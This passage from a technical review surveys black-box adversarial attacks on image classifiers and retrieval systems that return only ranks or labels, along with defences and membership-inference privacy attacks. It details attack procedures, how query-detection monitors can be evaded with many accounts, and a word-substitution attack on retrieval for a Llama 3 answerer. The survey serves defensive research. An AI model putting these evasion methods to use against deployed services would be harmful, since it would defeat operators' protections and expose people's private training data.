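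Large changes to the photograph also make an attack less effective when only a short list is visible. On the Stanford collection with five products and a list of five, NES scored 0.185 with a budget of 2/255 but 0.030 with 16/255, because the larger changes pushed products off the list. With the full list visible, the same increase in budget raised its score from 0.254 to 0.368.

Rank feedback can also come fairly close to having the model's parameters. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-LTM*, attacked systems that fetch passages for a language model and connect them through a graph of facts before the model answers a question. The attacker replaces words in the question, keeping its meaning roughly intact, so that the passages it originally retrieved fall down the list. A passage in the top K contributes in proportion to

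max(K − rank + 1, 0)

This is the discretised score of Ilyas and colleagues plus one, with a floor at zero. Last place therefore counts as 1 and a missing passage as 0. Higher-ranked passages carry more weight, and the attacker keeps a new word only if the total falls. The attacker doesn't need noisy copies, because it tries whole words instead of estimating a slope.

When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote the answers, an attacker who saw only ranks lowered the average answer-quality score from 30.8 to 19.8. An attacker with the retrieval system's gradients lowered it to 14.7. The drop from the rank-only attack was about two thirds as large, although the two attackers also chose replacement words differently.

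### The Google Cloud Vision attack

Ilyas and colleagues used the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for at most ten labels per image. The service had thousands of labels, and Google didn't publish the full list.

They took a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "skiing" and "ski" among other things, and chose as the target "dog", which wasn't in the original output. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced an image that looked like the skiers but received the following labels.

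| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Dog | 91% |
| Dog Like Mammal | 87% |
| Snow | 84% |
| Arctic | 70% |
| Winter | 67% |

Four more labels followed, from "Ice" at 65% to "Glacial Landform" at 50%. The attack only needed the number next to "Dog" to rise as the image became more dog-like to the classifier.

The perturbation budget was 0.1, twice the one in the InceptionV3 tests. Ilyas and colleagues present one image and give no success rate or query count, so we know the attack was possible but not how reliable it was. The attack also used the returned scores. Their method for ranked labels could in principle have run on the same output without the scores, but they didn't report trying it on Google's service.

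Ilyas and colleagues had also run an untargeted attack on the service in 2017, using a photograph of a rifle. The output also contained "weapon" and "firearm", so lowering the score of only the top label would have achieved little. When labels overlap like this, an attacker has to decide which ones count as the same answer. Ilyas and colleagues included all labels related to guns and minimised the highest score among them, again with a budget of 0.1.

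Other attacks on restricted services also relied on scores. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, broke Google Cloud Vision by adding or subtracting one fixed pattern at a time. This method requires continuous confidence values. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) describes an attack that doesn't start from a real photograph. The attacker lowers the current label's score until that label leaves the top k, picks a target from the labels then in the top k, and raises the target's score.

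### Attacks on the ranking itself

Many services present several labels, so an attack that changes only the top one may have less effect than its success rate implies. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on a ResNet-50, searching at length for the smallest change. The attack reached its target class on every ImageNet photograph, but the true class was still among the top five for 87% of them, at an average rank of 2.6.

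A top-K attack aims at the whole list. In the untargeted version, the attacker drives the true class out of the top K. In the targeted version, the attacker picks K wrong classes and makes them fill the first K places. An ordered attack also fixes the sequence. Suppose a classifier has five classes and the attacker wants the list to begin with classes 2, 3 and 1. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, write this goal as four inequalities between logits:

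z₂ > z₃, z₃ > z₁, z₁ > z₄, z₁ > z₅

A temperature doesn't affect any of them, so it can only make the search harder for an attacker who relies on scores.

Zhang and Wu's attack borrows the idea behind distillation. They wrote down the probabilities they wanted the classifier to produce, based on logits of 10 for the first target, 9.7 for the second, 9.4 for the third and so on, with far lower values for all other classes. They then changed the image until the classifier's output came close to those probabilities. With five random targets and 30 optimisation steps per trial, the attack succeeded on 80.7% of photographs on average, compared with 29.3% for a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that Zhang and Wu had extended to ordered lists. With 1,000 steps, both attacks reached 100%, but Zhang and Wu's made smaller changes to the images. In the 30-step test, their attack succeeded 99.9%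 of the time when the targets were the five classes the network considered most likely after the true one, and 68.6% of the time when they were the five least likely.

Paniagua and colleagues argue that such loss functions can undo progress, because they may push on all the targets even when these are already in the right relative order. Their method works on the features that feed the network's last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum. At each step it solves for the nearest set of features that satisfies all the inequalities, then changes the image to move its features towards that set. In 60 steps against a vision transformer, it placed 10 random classes in the right order for 84.8% of photographs, 15 for 70.6% and 20 for 59.6%. The average L2 change rose from 5.08 to 8.65.

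These attacks need the model's parameters, so altering the served scores doesn't stop them. *TkML-AP* (2021), which also needs the parameters, attacks classifiers that assign several correct labels to one image. Like the others, it succeeds less often as k rises.

*GSBAK* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended top-K attacks to attackers who can only query the model. The attacker needs the probability of every class, and the K targets may appear in any order. A change that helps one target often hurts another. Suppose three targets have probabilities of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.10. One change to the image gives 0.13, 0.14 and 0.11, while another gives 0.11, 0.12 and 0.11. Both raise the lowest of the three, but only the first raises them all. *GSBAK* therefore gives more weight to random directions that help more targets and produce larger gains. Once all the targets are in the top K, the attacker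 follows the boundary of that region towards the original image.

They compared this method with a version of Square Attack they had adapted to the same goal. The table shows success rates for targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, with an L2 budget of 4 and up to 40,000 queries.

| Number of target classes (K) | Reza and colleagues | Adapted Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 52.4% |
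| 3 | 78.8% | 31.8% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 19.7% |

The targets came from the top K labels of another real photograph, so they were often related. Zhang and Wu's results suggest that random targets would probably be harder. Removing the true class from the top K was much easier. The new method did so for 99.3% of photographs at K = 1 and 92.6% at K = 4, with half the L2 budget and 30,000 queries.

Reza and colleagues didn't test the attack against altered scores, but its weights depend on small differences in probability, so flattening and rounding the scores, or scaling them randomly, would probably disrupt it. The attack needs only the labels to check whether the targets fill the top K. An attacker could try replacing each target's probability with its average rank over noisy copies of the input, as Ilyas and colleagues did for a single target, but this would take many more queries.

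Zhou and colleagues showed on live services that an attacker can push results toward a chosen order without using scores. JD SnapShop, a shopping service in China, returns the 50 products most similar to an uploaded photograph and allowed each user 500 queries a day. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, they kept the first product in place and reversed the order of the next four, using 200 queries in about three minutes. The service also returned similarity scores, but they ignored these to make the test harder.

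The attack was much less effective on longer sequences. In trials on Bing's visual search with 100 queries each and a budget of 8/255, the average score was 0.452 for five products, 0.152 for ten and 0.001 for 25, which is no better than chance. The attack also failed when many products had exactly the same similarity score. For a photograph of a machine-learning textbook, JD's service gave identical scores to every product from 22nd to 50th place, and Zhou and colleagues could not change the order among them. A classifier that rounded its scores before sorting would create such ties among its lower classes, but its ranking would also be less informative for other users.

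## Attacks on the top label alone

An attacker who sees only the predicted class can't search the way Square Attack does, because the classifier still returns "cat" after nearly every small change to the cat photograph. Top-label attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, usually one that looks nothing like the original, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues worked this way, but took a median of 2.7 million queries to reach a chosen target class. Later methods need far fewer because they get more information from each label.

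### Walking along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective top-label attack on large image networks. Its untargeted form works as follows.

1. Start from random noise that the classifier doesn't label cat.
2. Move a short way in a random sideways direction, keeping the distance from the cat photograph the same, and query the classifier.
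3. If the label is still wrong, move slightly closer to the cat photograph and query again.
4. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous one. Repeat from step 2.

A targeted attack starts from a real photograph of the target class and accepts only that label.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. If the boundary between the two labels is roughly flat near the current image, about half of all sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the moves are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, so the attack shortens them. It adjusts the steps towards the photograph in a similar way, and stops when those steps are close to zero.

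The Boundary Attack's final images were about as close to the originals as those from white-box attacks. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its median L2 change was about 15% larger than DeepFool's and about a third smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The second comparison favours the Boundary Attack, because Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack without searching for the best constant c for each image. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries per image to converge, though far fewer were enough to make the change hard to see. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries turned a photograph of a Dalmatian into an image that people would recognise as a cat but the network still labelled a Dalmatian.

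Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models that identified brands and celebrities. The service returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the name of the top result. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most of the changes averaged 8 to 25 steps out of 255 per pixel value, which left slightly visible noise in some images.

### Turning labels into distances

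The Boundary Attack throws away every move that ends on the wrong side, and learns nothing about how far away the boundary was. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a way to get a number out of the labels. For a direction θ from the original image x₀, they define

g(θ) = the smallest distance λ > 0 at which the label of x₀ + λ × θ/‖θ‖ is wrong

The attacker then looks for the direction in which this distance, g, is shortest. Although the label jumps from cat to dog, g usually changes smoothly with direction, so ordinary minimisation methods that don't need gradients can work on it.

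Suppose the label changes from cat to dog at a distance of 2.2 in some direction. The attacker queries at distances 1, 2 and 3 and gets cat, cat and dog, so the boundary lies between 2 and 3. The attacker then repeatedly queries the midpoint of the remaining interval and gets dog at 2.5, dog at 2.25, cat at 2.125 and cat at 2.1875. After seven queries, the attacker knows that the boundary is between 2.1875 and 2.25, and each further query halves that interval.

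To improve the direction, the attack adds a small random vector u, measures the distance again and estimates the slope:

ĝ = (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β × u

This is the same kind of estimate that score-based attacks make, but it uses the distance to the boundary instead of the margin. Cheng and colleagues set β to 0.005 and average over 20 random vectors before each step. They prove that if g is smooth and the distances are accurate enough, the number of steps needed to shrink the gradient of g to size δ grows at most as d/δ², where d is the number of pixel values.

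On an ImageNet ResNet-50, their attack reached an average L2 change of 3.11 after about 237,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 3.77 after 261,000. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, this time with a proper search for c, reached 1.94. In targeted attacks on MNIST, their attack needed about a quarter as many queries as the Boundary Attack for a similar result, but on CIFAR-10 its final result was slightly worse. It also worked on gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no useful gradients even for someone who has the parameters.

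Measuring each distance takes several queries, and each step needs at least 20 distances, so an attacker can easily use hundreds of queries to turn the direction slightly.

### Letting the labels vote

HopSkipJump spends only one query on each random direction. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, repeat three operations, starting from a misclassified image.

1. Search by halving along the line between the current image and the original until the image lies almost on the boundary, on the wrong side. For a CIFAR-10 image and an L2 distance, this takes about 18 queries.
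2. Query many points a tiny distance δ away in random directions, and use the labels to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong. Then return to step 1, which brings the image closer to the original than before.

For the second operation, each direction u gets a vote φ of +1 if the label there is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is

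v = (1/(B − 1)) × Σ (φ_b − φ̄) × u_b

where B is the number of directions and φ̄ is the average vote. If the boundary is flat, all the directions with a vote of +1 point at least partly away from the correct class. Their sideways parts are random and mostly cancel, so the sum points roughly along the gradient of the margin. Subtracting φ̄ corrects for an image that isn't exactly on the boundary. If 55 of 100 labels are wrong, φ̄ is 0.1, and the votes count as 0.9 and −1.1. The attack starts with 100 directions and uses more in later rounds, as the estimate has to become more precise.

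The table shows the median L-infinity change for untargeted attacks on a 20-layer ResNet (CIFAR-10) and a ResNet-50 (ImageNet).

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet, 5,000 | ImageNet, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.248 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

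The table is a little unfair to the older attacks, which minimise the L2 norm, but HopSkipJump did better on that norm too. On CIFAR-10, its median L2 change after 1,000 queries was 0.56, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack and 2.07 for the attack of Cheng and colleagues.

### Why label-preserving defences have no effect

All three attacks choose each query using only the labels received so far and some random numbers. As with ranked labels, a defence that doesn't change those labels therefore has no effect on the attack.

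This holds however the defence alters the scores, so it applies to a fixed temperature, the Dashed Line Defense and Random Logit Scaling (RLS). It also applies to Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), except in the rare cases where the optimisation changes a label. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this limit for RLS, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge it for the Dashed Line Defense.

Defensive distillation falls outside the argument because it trains a new network, whose boundaries may lie elsewhere. But the median L2 change the Boundary Attack needed was only 8% larger on a distilled MNIST network than on an ordinary one, and 52% larger on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump fooled a distilled MNIST network on 86% of digits with 1,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.3. With the same budget and 50,000 queries, it fooled an adversarially trained network on only 11%. Adversarial training moves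 the boundary away from the images, so an attacker who sees only labels must also make larger changes to cross it.

### Do top-label attacks cost too much?

Defenders, including Dashtbani et al. and Chen et al. (who proposed AAA), usually answer that these attacks are too slow to matter. Chen et al. add that attackers have no reason to do without scores, since real services have to report confidence.

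On an undefended network, top-label attacks need far more queries than score-based ones. Square Attack, with a budget of 0.05, needed a median of 11 queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50. HopSkipJump's median change on the same type of network was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000, so it would have reached 0.05 on half the photographs after roughly 1,200 queries, about a hundred times as many as Square Attack. But 1,200 queries would have cost only about $3 at Clarifai's 2018 price, and would have taken less than a minute at the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's vision service allowed in 2019.

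An attacker facing a defence that distorts the scores has to compare those scores with the labels. The table compares HopSkipJump's results on CIFAR-10 with those of Square Attack against two defences. No defence that preserves the labels would change the HopSkipJump figures.

| Attack | Defence | L-infinity budget | Queries | Images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | AAA, linear | 8/255 | 2,500 | about 15% |
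| HopSkipJump | none | 8/255 | 1,000 | about 70% |
| Square Attack | RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 43% to 53% |
| HopSkipJump | none | 0.05 | 5,000 | more than half |

The networks differ, so small gaps mean little, but the gap in the first two rows is large. Against AAA, an attacker would do better to ignore the scores and use only the label. The adaptive attacks on these defences also need many queries, with the Pendulum attack on AAA averaging more than 2,000 per success.

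These results also cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' comparison with RamBoAttack, which had almost no effect with 2,500 queries and an L2 budget of 1.5. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump caused 70% to 90% of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images to be misclassified, with an L2 change of about 0.9. RamBoAttack was evidently a poor choice for so few queries, and using it made top-label attacks look weaker than they were.

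The case for returning only the top label is stronger when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, the targeted version of HopSkipJump still needed a median L-infinity change of 0.091, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright say that an imperceptible targeted change takes tens of thousands of queries. Ilyas and colleagues, who had access to every probability, needed a median of 11,550 queries with the change limited to 0.05.

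Laboratory tests may also underestimate how hard the attack is on a real service. HopSkipJump sets the probe size δ to the current distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values. At an L2 distance of 0.56 on CIFAR-10, the probes change each value by less than a thousandth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Saving the probes as ordinary image files would round away nearly all of that change, as with the noise that Ilyas and colleagues used, so the attacker would have to probe further from the boundary, where the estimate is less accurate.

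However, top-label attacks have improved since 2019. Many newer ones are ray searches, which look for the direction with the nearest boundary, as the attack of Cheng and colleagues does. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions without measuring both distances. If the boundary is at 2.1 in one direction and 2.2 in the other, querying both at 2.15 gives a wrong label only in the first, so the first is better. The attack outperformed four leading top-label attacks on six ImageNet models, but this comparison doesn't show how far it still trails a score-based attack.

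*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses substitute models to guide the search, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the optimisation. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) restricts the search to a discrete set of directions, and *GuidedRay* (2026) addresses targeted attacks, which are harder. The HopSkipJump figures above therefore probably overstate how many queries an attack now needs.

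### PredCoin

To hinder a top-label attack, a defender has to change some labels, make the network more robust or limit queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright point out that every such attack has to query near the decision boundary, which suggests changing labels only there.

*PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) adds a small second network that uses the classifier's three highest probabilities to classify each query as a likely attacker's probe or not. If it flags a query, the service returns the second most likely class instead of the top one with probability 1/2. HopSkipJump's votes are then +1 or −1 with equal probability on either side of the boundary, so their average no longer gives a useful direction.

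The table shows the median change that HopSkipJump needed after 50,000 queries.

| Data | L2, undefended | L2, PredCoin | L-infinity, undefended | L-infinity, PredCoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.094 | 0.431 | 0.006 | 0.043 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 7.214 | 0.006 | 0.122 |

The defence works much better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the changes grew several times larger but mostly stayed small enough to be useful. Their median was 0.043, within the budget of 0.05 that Dashtbani and colleagues allowed.

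The defence lowers accuracy for honest users by 1.16 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.31 on ImageNet, and makes predictions 22% and 9% slower, respectively. A coin toss can make at most half of the answers it affects wrong, so the ImageNet loss implies that the detector flagged at least one in eight ordinary photographs.

Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker knows the detector and looks for probes the detector will miss. Such probes existed for only about 6% of the directions, and the attack mostly did worse than the ordinary one.

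The second attack sends each probe several times, and five or more copies were enough to stop PredCoin from disrupting the search. The attacker can't learn a flagged image's true label by repeating the probe, because the coin is fair, but five answers for that image will all agree only one time in 16. When the answers disagree, the attacker knows the image is in the flagged region, and can search for the edge of that region instead of the edge between labels. The defence has in effect created new adversarial examples, because an image just inside the region gets a wrong label half the time, even if the classifier itself is right about it.

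Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues replaced the coin with a fixed rule. It adds up the outputs of the classifier's first layer and changes the label if the last digit of the sum is even, so identical queries always get the same answer. This stopped the repeated-query attack and reduced accuracy by about as much as the coin had. But an attacker could probably make the label vary randomly again by adding a little noise to each copy of a query, because even noise far too small to affect the classifier's prediction would alter the last digit.

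Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest the simpler option of answering "unknown" when confidence is low. According to Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, this helps against targeted attacks but not untargeted ones, presumably because an untargeted attacker only wants to prevent the correct answer, and "unknown" does that.

### Randomising only the doubtful inputs

Adding random noise to the input can also change labels near the boundary, but it reduces accuracy for everyone. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, apply the noise only when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold τ. Most ordinary images are above τ and get no noise. An attacker searching for the boundary has to go below τ, because two classes tie at the boundary and neither can have a probability above one half. In one example, a photograph of a cat starts with a confidence of 0.977. As the attacker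 blends in a photograph of a bird, the confidence in cat falls to 0.690, then 0.571, and finally 0.440, where the two classes are almost level.

They first calibrated the classifier with temperature scaling, so that the threshold would mean roughly the same thing on different networks. They then attacked it with PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump built for classifiers that give random answers. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 3, 20,000 queries and a noise level of 0.05.

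| Confidence below which noise applies | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| Every input | 82% | 71% |

A threshold of 0.8 recovers nearly all the clean accuracy but loses 12 points under attack. The obvious alternative, adding weaker noise to every input, also kept 94% clean accuracy at a noise level of 0.02, with 53% under attack. The threshold did six points better under attack, but that difference is hard to distinguish from chance because each under-attack figure comes from only 100 images.

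The ImageNet tests are even weaker evidence about the defence, because PopSkipJump barely worked on ImageNet without the defence. The undefended network was still 97% accurate after 40,000 queries, with an L2 budget of 21. The original HopSkipJump had reached a median L2 change of 0.84 on an ImageNet network with half as many queries.

The threshold method's performance also depends heavily on the attack used. At 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, it kept 43% accuracy under PopSkipJump, while an adversarially trained network kept 83%. Against SurFree, an attack designed for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, Zimmer and colleagues used JPEG compression instead of noise and kept 84% accuracy, compared with 76% for adversarial training.

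An attacker could also avoid the defence by submitting an image that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, since the defence does nothing when confidence is above the threshold. Carlini and Wagner made such images on a substitute network when they attacked defensive distillation. A top-label attack normally ends near the boundary, but the attacker could push the image further past it if the perturbation budget allowed.

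### Watching for suspicious sequences

Another approach leaves the model's answers unchanged and looks for signs of an attack in the queries. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed one such system in 2020, and Blacklight appeared the same year. Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues describe these systems as storing the queries they receive and treating a user as malicious if too many are similar. HopSkipJump should be easy to detect this way because it sends at least a hundred almost identical images in every round.

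Needing 1,200 queries hinders an attacker only if someone is counting them. Fu and colleagues note that detection limits how many queries an attacker can make, but regard it as largely a separate problem from their own. The two approaches could still complement each other. A limit of 100 similar queries would stop HopSkipJump in its first round, but would do little against Square Attack on an undefended network, where half the ImageNet photographs took 11 queries or fewer. Distorting the scores would make Square Attack need more queries, and some of those attacks would then reach the limit.

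Detection requires the operator to provide storage and a comparison for every query, and it can block honest customers. Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues object that nobody has shown that ordinary users don't send similar queries. Someone who uploads a burst of photographs or consecutive video frames would send similar queries.

They also point out that an attacker can use many accounts. Spread over a hundred accounts, HopSkipJump's 1,200 queries come to 12 each, too few to stand out if the service checks each account separately. Comparing queries across all accounts would catch this, but it would also flag more honest customers whose images resemble somebody else's. An attacker could respond by spacing the probes further apart to make them less alike, but the estimated direction would then be less accurate, so the attack would need more probes.

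## Temperature scaling and attacks on private training data

Some attackers want to learn about a classifier's training data rather than fool it into making mistakes. That data may include medical records, purchases or photographs of faces. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a record they already have was in the training data. Model inversion attackers start with only a class, such as one person in a face recognition system, and try to reconstruct what that class looks like.

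Membership inference and model inversion both use confidence scores, so operators have tried to stop them by changing the scores. Raising the temperature flattens the scores, which makes membership inference slightly harder but can make model inversion much easier.

### Membership inference

A classifier is usually more confident about examples it was trained on than about new ones, especially if it has overfitted, or partly memorised its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) uses this difference to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a classifier on patients with a particular disease, anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the training data learns the patient's diagnosis.

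The attack has four steps.

1. Train several "shadow" models on data similar to the target's, keeping track of which examples each one trained on.
2. Collect the shadow models' scores for examples they trained on and examples they didn't.
3. Train an attack model to tell the two sets of scores apart.
4. Send the record in question to the target, and pass the returned scores to the attack model.

The attacker needs only one query per record. This attack depends on how high the scores are for a single input, whereas Square Attack compares the scores of successive images.

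Shokri and colleagues tested several ways of giving the attacker less information, using 100-class classifiers trained on shopping histories and on Texas hospital stays. The table gives the share of records the attack sorted correctly into members and non-members, where guessing would get 50%.

| Mitigation | Purchases | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 83% |
| Scores for the top three classes only | 92% | 83% |
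| Score for the top class only | 89% | 82% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| Temperature of 5 | 88% | 79% |
| Temperature of 20 | 84% | 76% |
| Top label without a score | 66% | 73% |
| Regularisation in training (λ = 0.001) | 77% | 66% |

Raising the temperature to 20 weakened the attack more than truncating or rounding the scores did, but the attack still worked well. Without rounding, an attacker who knows the temperature can recover the original scores, so the attack model evidently failed to use information that was still there. Shokri and colleagues note that at a very high temperature the scores become almost uniform and reveal nothing, but this is true only if the service also rounds them.

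Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, reduces the overfitting itself. At the strength shown, it also raised the purchase classifier's accuracy on new records from 66% to 72%. Ten times as much regularisation cut the attack's accuracy to 53%, but lowered the classifier's to 63%.

The 66% for labels alone needs no sophisticated attack. An attacker can simply guess that every record the classifier gets right was in its training data. If half the records are members, this "gap attack" is right with probability

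1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

A classifier that correctly labels all its training records and 66% of new ones would give the attacker 67% accuracy. No defence that preserves the labels can reduce an attacker's accuracy below this figure.

### MemGuard

The attack model is itself a classifier, so it can be fooled by adversarial examples. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) uses this as a defence, altering the scores so that the attack model can't distinguish members of the training data from non-members. The defender doesn't know which attack model it faces, so it trains one and relies on the alterations also working against others.

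For each query, MemGuard first looks for the smallest change r to the list of probabilities s that makes the defender's own attack model report a 50% chance of membership. The altered probabilities must still add up to one and keep the same top class. The defence then applies r with probability

p = min(ε / ‖r‖₁, 1)

Here ‖r‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ε is the average distortion that the operator will accept. If ‖r‖₁ is 0.8 and ε is 0.4, MemGuard alters half the answers. It derives the random choice from the input, so the same record always gets the same scores and an attacker can't gain information by comparing repeated answers.

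On a set of location histories, the strongest of five attacks was right 81.1% of the time without the defence. The defence reduced all five to 50% with an average distortion of about 0.8 out of a possible 2. On images of tissue samples, a distortion of about 0.7 was enough to reduce the attacks to 50%.

But these classifiers had overfitted badly. The location classifier was 100% accurate on its training data and 60.32% on new data, so the gap attack would have been right about 70% of the time with or without MemGuard. For the tissue classifier it would have been right about 64% of the time, slightly more often than any of the five attacks without the defence. Jia and colleagues did test two attacks adapted to MemGuard, one trained on altered scores and one that rounded them. Both sorted the scores by size, which discards the information about whether the top class was correct.

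### Measuring confidence without scores

The gap attack can't distinguish a member from a non-member when the classifier gets both right. Two groups found a way to do so with labels alone. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, start from the simplest two-class model, logistic regression. If p is its confidence in the positive class and w its list of weights, an input's distance from the decision boundary is

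distance = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

With ‖w‖ = 2, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 1.47 from the decision boundary, and a confidence of 0.73 to about 0.50. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore does not need the confidence, and temperature scaling does not change the distance.

Deep networks don't follow this formula exactly, but their training examples also tend to lie further from the boundary. The attacker can measure the distance with HopSkipJump, the top-label attack that finds a nearby misclassified image. More crudely, the attacker can add random noise to many copies of the record and count how often the label stays correct. The attacker then guesses that records whose distance or count is above some threshold are members.

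The table compares the noise method, using 10,000 queries per record, with an attack that uses the scores.

| Data | Gap attack | Scores, undefended | Scores, MemGuard | Noise, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

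MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to chance and had no effect on the other attack. (On the census records, the noise method did no better than the gap attack, but the scores added little there either.) Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this kind of defence confidence masking, by analogy with gradient masking. They suggest comparing an attack that uses the scores with the gap attack. If the score-based attack does much worse, the defence is probably hiding information that the labels still reveal.

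The number of queries matters less than it does for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the HopSkipJump version matched the best score-based attack with about 2,500 queries per image, at a cost of about $0.25. With fewer than 100 queries, it still beat the gap attack by 4 percentage points.

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, measured the distances directly. For their most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump had to change training images by an average L2 distance of 1.08 before the label changed, and other images by only 0.11. After 131 queries per image, the attack had an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance.)

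The same paper also presents an attack that never sends the record to the target model. The attacker has the target model label a separate set of images, trains a substitute on those labels, and uses the substitute's scores. This attack reached an AUC of 0.94 on the same network, and an operator watching for repeated queries about one record would not detect it.

Both groups mostly attacked networks trained on small datasets, and these networks overfit more than a typical commercial model. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that every attack weakened as the training set grew. The defences that worked in their tests were strong regularisation and differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example and adds noise to the training updates. Both lowered accuracy. Training on shifted copies of each image reduced overfitting but made one of the label-only attacks stronger,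 because the network partly memorised the shifted copies too.

### Membership inference since 2023

*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) introduced HAMP, a defence meant to protect the labels as well as the scores. HAMP trains the network on soft labels and rewards less confident predictions. When the network answers a query, HAMP replaces its scores with those for an image of random noise, rearranged so that the classes keep their original order. Attacks identified an average of 13.48% of members in undefended models, 6.7% with MemGuard and 0.8% with HAMP. HAMP reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

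Average leakage over all members is a poor measure of the risk to the most vulnerable people. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) illustrate this with an absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and protects everyone else perfectly. It passes the usual tests if the dataset is large enough. They planted unusual examples, called canaries, to stand in for the most vulnerable records, and adapted the attack to each of five defences, including HAMP. They found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. Differentially private training protected privacy better than all five at similar accuracy, even with too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee.

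In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) reproduced the label-only attack on HAMP. They used canaries, which were images with deliberately wrong labels. The attacker queried 18 flipped or shifted versions of each canary and recorded how often the network gave the wrong label assigned to it. A network that was not trained on the canary is unlikely to give that label, so giving it often suggests that the canary was in the training data. The attack identified 28.5% of the canaries in the training data while wrongly flagging 0.1% of those outside it.

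The paper's own defence removes the examples that produce the largest gradients during training, and it held the same attack to 0.95%. The test favours this defence because it uses mislabelled images, which such a filter should catch. The filter discards unusual examples, up to about 10% of the training data in the paper's other experiments, and some of those will be legitimate records from small groups.

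These results set a lower bound on what a well-equipped attacker can do. Modi and colleagues used 64 shadow models. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites evidence that LiRA, a leading score-based attack, is barely better than guessing with only two shadow models. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks have usually needed many queries and have struggled to identify members without wrongly flagging many non-members. The 18-query result shows that neither limit holds for the most exposed records.

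Researchers still propose altering the model's outputs. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) adds random noise to the logits and reports that small amounts weaken an attack that relies on fine differences in confidence. As with earlier noise defences, an attacker could try to average out the noise, in this case by using many slightly different inputs.

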